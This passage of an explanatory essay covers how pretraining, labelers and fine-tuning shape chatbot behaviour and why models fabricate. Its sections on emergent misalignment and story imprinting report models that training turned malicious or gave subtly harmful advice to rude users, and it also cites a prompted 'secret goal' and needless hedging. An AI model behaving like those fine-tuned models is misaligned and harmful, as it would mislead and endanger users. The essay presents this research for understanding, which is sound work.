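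Vergara-Browne and colleagues think this also answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because a task may need little information for a good score but much more for an excellent one. That seems right, but the reported program lengths are only upper limits, because nobody can compute the true shortest program. The models' developers also included training data for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test in post-training, which may explain part of the collapse in length. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, so it did more than shorten the program.

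Another reason for caution in applying the result to labelers is that program length measures how much information an adaptation adds, and a little information can change a lot. A single bit is enough to decide whether a chatbot answers yes or no to a question about abortion. The tasks here also have answers that a program can score, unlike a request for advice about a divorce, where the labelers' idea of good advice could matter much more.

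### Popular misconceptions in web text

If most of a chatbot's knowledge comes from pretraining, that knowledge mostly reflects the people who wrote the web pages. The loss works the same way on their text as on the labelers' answers, so the model also learns a kind of average of these writers, and its probabilities lean toward what people write most often, whether or not it is true.

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a test of this called *TruthfulQA*. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance, and some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the tempting wrong answer is arthritis. The researchers tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other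 380 without this filtering.

The best model the researchers tested was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 percent less truthful than a model in the same family with 125 million. When the researchers changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual. They attributed the lower truthfulness to larger models being better at predicting what people write, including common mistakes.

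The design exaggerated the effect somewhat. The researchers had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them. They also counted noncommittal answers as truthful, which helped small models whose answers often had little content. But larger models also did worse when choosing among given answers, so vagueness can't explain the whole pattern.

Later results suggest that post-training can largely reverse it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, the company said the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA*, and that the large improvement came after preference training. The correct answers must mostly have been in the base model already, alongside the popular wrong ones, and the model learned from people's judgments which to give.

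The word "format" in the hypothesis fits this case worst, because repeating a myth and correcting it differ in substance, even if both answers were available from pretraining. As of late 2026, *TruthfulQA* is mainly of historical interest, because its questions and reference answers have been on the web for five years and a high score may only mean that a model has learned them.

### Simulating the labelers or playing a character

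A base model can continue a text as a believer in folk remedies would, or as a careful doctor would. Fine-tuning makes it favor one of them, and there are two accounts of how. In the average-labeler account, the model learns to produce what its labelers would write. In the rival account, the model infers a character from the labelers' answers and then produces what that character would say.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made an early case for the second account in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers the user's yes-or-no questions. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person would have chosen one object at the start. The researchers inferred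 that the model maintains many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation continues. The example doesn't decide between the two accounts, because a simulation of a randomly chosen labeler could also name a different object each time.

Marks and colleagues develop the idea into a theory of training called the persona selection model. It predicts that training on an answer makes the assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This offers a simple explanation of how a few thousand answers can be enough. Suppose a base model gives odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant in a dialogue is careful and honest rather than careless, and that a careful assistant would be twice as likely as a careless one to give each labeler's answer. Ten answers multiply the odds by 1,024 and make the careful assistant about 91 percent likely. After twenty,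 the chance of the careless one is below 1 in 10,000. Training adjusts parameters and doesn't literally calculate such odds, and real answers are not independent evidence, but the arithmetic illustrates why choosing among existing characters takes much less data than building one.

The two accounts often predict the same answer. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as either a character modeled on people or a human labeler would. The accounts make different predictions when the labelers would never have written the answer, or when training on one subject changes the answers on another.

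Marks and colleagues report a case of behavior that comes from pretraining. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model finished the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal in writing about AI risk. It is very unlikely that anyone wrote this as a good answer for Claude to copy. The researchers suggest that the model treats the assistant as an AI and draws on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. Because they supplied the idea of a secret goal, the result is evidence of where the model finds material for its character, but not evidence that it has a real plan.

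### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment best separate the two accounts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Yet when asked a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

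Imitation of the answers' writers does not predict this, since it would produce flawed code in response to requests for code and little change elsewhere. The character account predicts a broad change, because a person who secretly plants flaws in other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways. Betley and colleagues also tried a variation in which the user asked for the flawed code, explaining that it was for a class on computer security. The character account predicts no broad change in this case, because supplying the code is simply helpful, and the fine-tuned model did not become broadly malicious. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what it implied about whoever supplied it.

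Marks and colleagues recount that Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for features (patterns of internal activity) that became stronger in GPT-4o after such training. One feature controlled the harmful behavior more than any other, and adjusting it could increase or suppress that behavior. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model had learned from human writing.

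A defender of the average-labeler picture can reasonably reply that the model still imitates a writer. It infers what kind of person would have written the flawed code, then answers every question as that person would. But the model would then be imitating a person it inferred from the answers, who may be quite unlike the people paid to write them. A labeler following instructions can write patient, expert replies without being patient or an expert, and on this view the model would imitate the expert that the replies suggest.

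Other experiments change the assistant without showing it any answers to imitate. Marks and colleagues describe one in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although this training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so, from labelers or anyone else.

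*Story Imprinting* (2026) goes further by training models on stories in which no AI appears. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give helpful advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the helper, who from then on gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterward, in ordinary conversations on topics like cooking and home safety, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of cases where the user had been rude, and never when the user stayed polite. When trained only on the harmless stories, the model gave rude users harmful advice in 0.9 percent of cases.

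Both accounts have trouble explaining such a result. A labeler who writes a story about a spiteful adviser isn't a spiteful adviser, so imitating that labeler should only make the language model better at writing such stories. The persona selection model, at least in its simplest form, has a similar difficulty, because an assistant that writes a story on request is being obliging, whatever its characters do. The researchers note that their findings may conflict with the persona selection model.

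The researchers found that characters influenced the assistant more when it resembled them. In another experiment, they trained the model Kimi K2.6 on stories about helpful and dismissive advisers. In one version of the data, helpful advisers began to talk about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive advisers began to talk about crows. A second version swapped the two habits. The fine-tuned assistant picked up the helpful advisers' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive advisers' habit in about 10 percent. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had attached a new habit to a type of person rather than merely selecting an existing character, since no ordinary character in a base model's repertoire talks about bees on hearing the word "don't".

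The researchers used this effect to find out what sort of person the assistant resembles. They wrote stories about advisers who differed only in whether a sweatshirt or cup came from an elite university, such as Yale, or a less selective one. GPT-4.1 took on the elite advisers' habit in 49.6 percent of conversations and the others' in 21.7 percent. Opinions transferred too, and the model favored putting future generations first in 54.8 percent of its free-form answers when the elite characters argued for this, compared with 21.1 percent when they argued for people alive today. The result was less clear in a second test, in which the model chose between charities. Fine-tuning on stories with randomly assigned universities raised the share of choices favoring future generations from 16.3 to 69.2 percent, a larger change than the universities themselves produced.

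Yale graduates are very different from Mary from Ohio, but this result doesn't show that labelers are irrelevant. Companies hire educated people to write many of the answers used in training, so the resemblance to Yale graduates could come from them just as easily as from how books and web pages portray knowledgeable people. Separating these explanations would require repeating the experiment on models with identical pretraining but labelers who differ in education.

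The character account also has weaknesses. It is hard to refute, because it is easier to name a suitable character after an experiment than before it. Some behavior also doesn't resemble any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user that it was incorrect, and then apologized and said that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a limited model playing its character badly. That may be true, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behavior that doesn't fit a character.

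More importantly for Karpathy's example, an assistant's character leaves many details of its answers open. A helpful, well-read assistant could list any ten of several dozen sights in Amsterdam. The character account best explains how an assistant behaves in situations that no labeler covered, and it explains much less about where a particular sentence came from.

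## Why imitation teaches confidence without knowledge

A chatbot sometimes states as fact something false that no web page or labeler ever said. This is called a fabrication, or often a hallucination. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy traces fabrications to the way labelers write. He imagines training conversations that ask who Tom Cruise, Genghis Khan and the US senator John Barrasso are. The answers are correct and confident because the labeler either knew the person or looked them up. But the labeler does the research outside the conversation, so the model trains only on the question and the confident answer.

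Karpathy then invented a name, Orson Kovats, and asked Falcon 7B who that was. Falcon first described Kovats as an American author and science fiction writer, then as a character in a 1950s TV show, and then as a former minor league baseball player. Each answer reads like one a labeler would write about a real person. The model had no fact that favored any of them, so it spread its probability over many possible biographies, and each random draw produced a different one.

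A labeler who received this question would have searched for the name, found nobody and said so. Falcon's answers are what a labeler might have written after finding somebody, rather than what the average labeler would have written for this question.

Karpathy deliberately picked an old model, so his example doesn't show how often current chatbots invent people. When he asked the ChatGPT of early 2025 the same question and told it not to use the web, it didn't make up a biography and indicated that it had no information about such a person.

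### Guessing and withholding

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, made the general argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* presents as a podcast. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already contains this fact, so it learns to answer from its stored facts. If the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off movie, but the model contains nothing about *Solo*, the same training teaches it to name a movie without having the fact it needs. The labeler gives a correct answer in both cases and can't tell which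 facts the model already contains.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) describes two possible results of training a model on an answer containing facts it hasn't learned. The model may memorize the answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalize from the example, as the company wants, and learn to make things up.

Leo Gao had described the same problem in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and gave it a mathematical form. For a given question, let *h* stand for what the labeler found out but left out of the conversation, and *x* for the answer. Then

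$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A model that matches the labelers' answers without access to *h* behaves as if it had picked a value of *h* at random, weighted by how likely each value seemed, and then written like someone who had observed it. In the Kovats example, *h* is the person's occupation. Gao stressed that nothing in the output shows that the model has guessed.

The mismatch also occurs when the model knows more than the people it imitates. Gao expected such a model to ask for information it doesn't need and then decide as badly as those people would. Similarly, if a labeler writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, training teaches the model to withhold the answer.

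Including a few "I don't know" answers in the data doesn't solve this. If labelers give that answer to 3 percent of questions, the loss is lowest when the model also gives it about 3 percent of the time, on the kinds of questions labelers found hard. Those may not be the questions that are hard for the model. Instructing labelers to hedge has the same limitation, because they still don't know which questions the model can answer correctly.

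A reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's results contradict the argument. In the InstructGPT paper, models trained only on demonstrations fabricated less than GPT-3 and less than the versions with preference training. The reader was right that the argument had little evidence in 2023. But OpenAI had measured whether a model added details missing from a text the user supplied, for example when summarizing it. In such tasks, the prompt already contains the information the labeler uses, so the argument doesn't predict any harm from imitation. Goldberg also expected imitation to work well there.

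### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

A direct test requires knowing what a model knew before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this for the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, using short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They asked each question with ten different sets of four example answers. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

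They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as happened with the location of Benedict, which is in Hubbard County. Unknown facts made up 36 percent of the questions. They classed a fact as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets, which was true for 24 percent. The remaining 40 percent fell in between.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on questions that weren't in those datasets, so it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

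The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had barely reduced its accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had dropped considerably. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts answered 95.6 percent of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes. For a model fine-tuned only on highly known facts, accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 98.4 percent.

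A simple formula summarizes the results across all the datasets:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the whole dataset made up of questions about known facts that the model has learned to answer in fine-tuning, *u* is the same share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in percent. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training data, though by less. For example, a model that learned where unfamiliar places are could become worse at answering questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds, as Schulman had predicted.

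But the model may have forgotten things. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in small Qwen and Llama models. In one of them, accuracy on facts the model had known well peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 facts it hadn't known. Accuracy remained stable when the researchers left those new facts out.

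To find the cause, they made up places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds were equally new to the model, so if it were learning a habit of guessing, both should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. But with 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the names and 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the names and no more than 4 for the codes. Mixtures of name and code caused drops in between.

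Kaplan and colleagues concluded that similar names interfere with each other. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so training it to place Bergadena in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece. The researchers largely prevented this by penalizing the model when its probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. It then learned the new facts almost as well and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

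These results weaken the earlier experiment as evidence for Schulman's argument, but they don't refute the argument. Both studies measured whether a model still correctly answered questions it could answer before, not how it responds to questions it could never answer, as in the Kovats example. A model might also learn to guess only about things with names like Loc_fcfb46ee, which the test on real places wouldn't detect.

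### Guessing before and after the labelers

A model can learn to guess before labelers write any answers for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

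The paper argues that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Let |*V*| be the number of plausible statements that are true and |*E*| the number that are false. Turn the language model into a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, and test the judge on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The model's rate of false statements then satisfies

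$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

When a model has never read about a person, it has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible birthdays, 364 of which are wrong. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. If δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.7 percent for the model's answers, consistent with its actual error rate of 364 in 365.

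The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, which is the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to all the statements the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in the text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text very badly and have a large δ. The pretraining loss pushes δ toward zero, and so pushes the model to spread its guesses over the dates instead of declining to answer.

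*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves an earlier theorem, which gives a rough minimum rate at which a base model should fabricate facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should fabricate at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many things turn up only once in a sample, there are probably many others that didn't turn up at all. The theorem gives no reason for a model to fabricate facts it has read repeatedly, so it can't explain false references to well-known books and articles. It also doesn't cover the popular misconceptions that models pick up from web text.

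Post-training could correct the guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists because of the tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". A company that picks its models by such scores will tend to pick the ones that guess.

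The basic mechanism here is the same as in the imitation account. The model learns to predict text by people who had information it lacks, and the loss favors a plausible guess. It matters little whether the writer was a labeler who had looked up a senator or a journalist who knew a birthday.

The accounts differ over how much depends on the labelers. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a company could train on perfect demonstrations and still get a model that guesses. They also differ over reinforcement learning. Schulman hoped it would teach models when to express doubt, but training toward tests that count only right answers would teach them to guess. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 show that post-training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and after reinforcement learning they matched less well.

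The two accounts are compatible. Pretraining probably explains why the model has a guess available, and the demonstrations probably explain why it sounds as sure of the guess as someone who has checked. The claim about benchmarks is the least certain. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but they don't show how closely companies' training follows the tests.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

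Schulman observed that language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. Karpathy presumes that some part of the network becomes active when the model is uncertain, but that ordinary demonstrations don't connect this activity to the words "I don't know". The fix is to add examples that do, and he describes roughly how Meta did this for its Llama 3 models.

The developers take a passage from the training text and have a language model write factual questions about it, with answers. They put each question to the model they are training several times, without showing it the passage, and have another model compare its replies with the correct answer. Karpathy tried this on Mistral 7B with an article about the ice hockey goaltender Dominik Hašek. Mistral answered "the Buffalo Sabres" all three times when he asked which team Hašek had played for. When he asked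 how many Stanley Cups Hašek had won, it first answered four and later none, but the correct answer is two. Since the model evidently can't answer this question correctly, the developers add a conversation to the training data in which the assistant replies to it that it doesn't know or doesn't remember.

No competent labeler would have written that reply, because anyone can look up Hašek's record. It is the right training answer only because this particular model has not retained the record. On such questions, the model becomes more honest when it stops imitating what a labeler would say. The examples are therefore specific to one model. Goldberg warned that a model trained on another model's answers may learn to decline questions that it could have answered. This risk applies to developers who rely heavily on answers from other models, as the Olmo team did.

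Gekhman and colleagues tested a simple version of the repair. They took a dataset in which PaLM 2-S didn't know half the facts, and changed the answers for that half to "I don't know". The table shows results per 100 test questions for a model trained on the changed dataset and one trained on the original answers, both at the early stopping point.

| | Original answers | "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
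| Right | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Wrong | 57.0 | 22.4 |
| Declined | 0 | 41.3 |
| Score if only right answers count | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Score if each mistake costs a point | −14.0 | 13.9 |

The retrained model made far fewer mistakes, but it also gave about seven fewer right answers per 100 questions, so it apparently left unanswered some questions it could have answered correctly. With 50 passes of training, 61.8 percent of the answers it gave were still correct, while the other model's accuracy fell to 38.8 percent.

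Which model looks better depends on the scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model that is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

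which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50 percent a mistake costs one point, as in the last row of the table, and at 90 percent it costs nine.

Goldberg suggested similar rewards for reinforcement learning, with a high score for right answers, a fairly low one for declining to answer and a heavy penalty for wrong answers. Preference training did not work this way when Schulman spoke. OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but gave no good measure of how much more correct that answer was. Labelers also sometimes lacked the information to check a claim, so they could prefer a confident fabrication.

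Web search removes the cause more directly. Developers add special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a search query. When the model produces the end marker, the program running it pauses, sends the query to a search engine and adds the text it finds to the conversation for the model to use as it continues. Karpathy estimates that a few thousand examples are enough to teach a model when and how to search. This puts the model in much the same position as the labeler, who also looked things up before answering. When Karpathy asked ChatGPT about Orson Kovats, it searched by default and listed several people the name might refer to, along with its sources.

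Search does not remove every reason to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search may find nothing useful, and that a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess in that case. Search also doesn't help with mistakes that don't come from missing facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the right answer, one, by spelling out the word and checking each letter, without looking anything up.

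## Who the labelers are and what they are told to write

How carefully a labeler researches an answer and how confident the answer sounds depend on who the labeler is and what the company has asked for. Companies rarely publish much about either, but OpenAI's InstructGPT paper has an appendix on how the company chose its labelers, who they were and what they thought of the job.

### The team behind InstructGPT

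OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a training-data supplier. Ouyang and colleagues selected them with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text (anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings) and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for at least 75 percent agreement with its researchers and a writing score of 6, though it applied these cutoffs loosely. The test therefore favored people who already judged answers much as OpenAI did.

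Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters of them were under 35. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, but none had a doctorate. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22 percent each and Americans 17 percent. Those percentages fit 18 replies, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

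InstructGPT's labeler survey is weak evidence for general claims about who trains chatbots. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up half of all OpenAI's crowd workers. In the survey, those two groups together were eight people on one team several years ago.

When two labelers compared the same answers, they agreed about 73 percent of the time, while two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison were equally hard, 73 percent would mean that each labeler departed from the group's usual choice about one time in six, since two labelers agree when both make the usual choice or both depart from it (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). In practice, some comparisons are obvious, and labelers split almost evenly on others. Researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries also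 agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so the labelers weren't unusually erratic.

To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to just one labeler each, so nobody could tell from the data whether another labeler would have disagreed.

Even so, the choice of labelers within the team seems to have mattered little. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups and repeatedly trained a reward model on the choices of four of them. It predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of the group it hadn't seen 69.6 percent. The labelers evidently shared most of their standards, but they had also passed the same test and read the same instructions. OpenAI hired a second group without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. This is weaker evidence of a shared standard, because GPT-3's answers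 were often so poor that almost anyone would have rejected them.

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name the labelers, themselves and OpenAI's customers. Labelers wrote 89 percent of the prompts for the demonstrations, so they largely decided both the questions and the answers at that stage. Customers supplied 80 percent of the prompts for the comparisons and all of those for the final stage of reinforcement learning. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees and was therefore biased toward people they knew. Labelers usually had to guess from the prompt why a customer wanted an answer.

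The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also pointed out that the labelers' stated preferences depended on the instructions, who gave the instructions, and the work being a paid job.

### From an instruction to a habit

A labeler scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. The labeler then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst.

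Labelers were told that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. Some of the advice was very specific, such as not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the president of the United States. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations. This supports Karpathy's point that a labeler's own opinions have little effect, since the standard changed at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also generally told labelers to skip answers they lacked the expertise to evaluate, so the model had less human judgment to learn from on specialized subjects.

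Instructions can also have unwanted effects. The researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and what the pumpkin was made of, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break, crack or be obliterated. This was better than GPT-3's answer, which was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, but the researchers considered it needless hedging, since the pumpkin would very likely explode.

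Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know. Labelers may then have tended to rank cautious answers higher, and the reward model would have learned that preference. A ranking records which answers a labeler preferred but not why, so it can't show that a labeler who valued caution about a medical prognosis would have found it silly in an answer about a pumpkin.

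The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by training another model on rankings made without the instruction. They also chose the prompt to illustrate a weakness, so it is weak evidence of how often InstructGPT hedged. But the explanation is plausible, and it complicates the idea that the model answers as an average labeler would. Probably no labeler on the team would have written that answer about the pumpkin. The habit would have come from many small choices between answers a model had written.

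InstructGPT's answer about eating socks after meditating is another case where the model's output differed from what the labeling instructions called for. Under the instructions for the final evaluations, a good answer to a similar question, why Hillary Clinton went to jail, should reject the premise and should not say "It's not totally clear". InstructGPT's answer about socks began with the statement that the question had no clear answer. So even someone who had read all the labeling instructions could not have reliably predicted what the model would do.

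### Rulebooks that became public

Later labeling instructions are mostly confidential, and the public has learned about them mainly through leaks. Karpathy's claim that they run to hundreds of pages appears to be accurate for at least one company. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defines what the company's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when they build and train its chatbots. Reuters reported that the rules had let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. A contractor who applies such a rule is carrying out the company's judgment, even if they strongly disagree with it. Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best available documentation of how to expect a chatbot to behave.

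The magazine *Inc.* found another set of guidelines, last updated in July 2024, from Surge AI. According to Futurism, Surge is a middleman that hires contractors to train commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude. Its guidelines cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit material, among other subjects. A chatbot must refuse to write an essay that accuses gay people in general of promoting a "gay agenda". If a user asks for a good joke about gay people, it may tell one that isn't insulting. The guidelines explain that the user may only want inoffensive humor, and suggest a joke about straight and gay French fries.

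Labelers are supposed to reach the same verdict whether they find all such jokes distasteful or none of them objectionable. A written rule makes labelers interchangeable in this way, but it can't cover everything, and the labeler still has to decide whether a particular joke is insulting. The Surge document also shows that the judgment of a data supplier's managers may affect an answer, because they may have written rules that the AI company's own researchers would have put differently.

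Leaked project files show that some instructions address a particular model's weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI kept documents for its clients in public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Business Insider* reviewed 85 of them, totaling thousands of pages. They included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described problems with its chatbot Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them.

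This affects what "average" can mean. If a company asks labelers for answers mainly where its model does badly, those answers mostly correct the model's weaknesses and are not a fair sample of what labelers would write about everything. On questions the model already handles well, labelers may have contributed nothing since an earlier version of the model.

### From general workers to specialists

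InstructGPT's labelers were mostly educated generalists. Companies that supply training data now recruit specialists, including lawyers, physicians, programmers and screenwriters. Mercor, founded in 2023, says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with university degrees. Both companies sell this expertise, so they have an incentive to report large numbers.

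Many of these people need the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find a job. The person writing a chatbot's answers to legal questions may well be a qualified lawyer, but not necessarily one clients would seek out.

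Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares the typical hourly rates that platforms advertise, found 3,988 open roles with a stated rate on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the typical advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California who began working on the platform Outlier in 2024, did less specialized work. She reviewed real, anonymized conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, usually in 30-minute blocks, and told Nieman Lab that most projects averaged $17 to $20 an hour.

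An advertised hourly rate doesn't guarantee a steady income, because the work can stop at any time. A study led by labor researcher Tim Newman found that about 86 percent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, according to Futurism. The same article describes a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who was relying on food stamps when she applied for a $55-an-hour role at Mercor.

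The tasks have also changed. Partika scored answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Specialists now write many of these rubrics, which give the company a labeler's standards but not necessarily any of the labeler's prose. People still write complete answers, though. A contributor to The Spinoff described a project in which each person found public-domain images, invented questions that required a chatbot to reason about them, and wrote the ideal response. This is almost exactly the task Karpathy imagined, except that the labeler also made up the question.

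Labelers' working conditions affect how much thought goes into each answer. Karpathy's labeler spends 20 minutes on an answer about the sights of Amsterdam. According to Fortune (2023), Ed Stackhouse, who checked the accuracy of Bard's answers for the data company Appen, said that workers might get two minutes for something that would take 15 to verify. He warned that such checks could lead Bard to give bad advice about prescriptions. Stackhouse was in a dispute with Appen over his dismissal, and his account doesn't establish how much the checks affected Bard. But in two minutes a worker can see whether an answer is fluent and polite and often can't find out whether it is true, so a physician with that little time may do no better on the facts than a generalist with 20 minutes.

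More recent accounts describe similar pressures. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems data workers face in the United States. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who annotated data for Invisible Technologies says she earned more when she completed more tasks, which is an incentive to work fast.

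Rapid turnover makes it harder to learn a long rulebook. A screenwriter whose account appeared on Longreads (2026) was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. OpenAI had kept InstructGPT's team small so that researchers could talk with labelers who did the job full time, and it answered their questions in a shared chat room. All 19 labelers in its survey said the instructions made clear what to do, and most said the pay was fair. InstructGPT is therefore a poor guide to how consistently a workforce of tens of thousands applies its instructions.

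### When a model writes the answer

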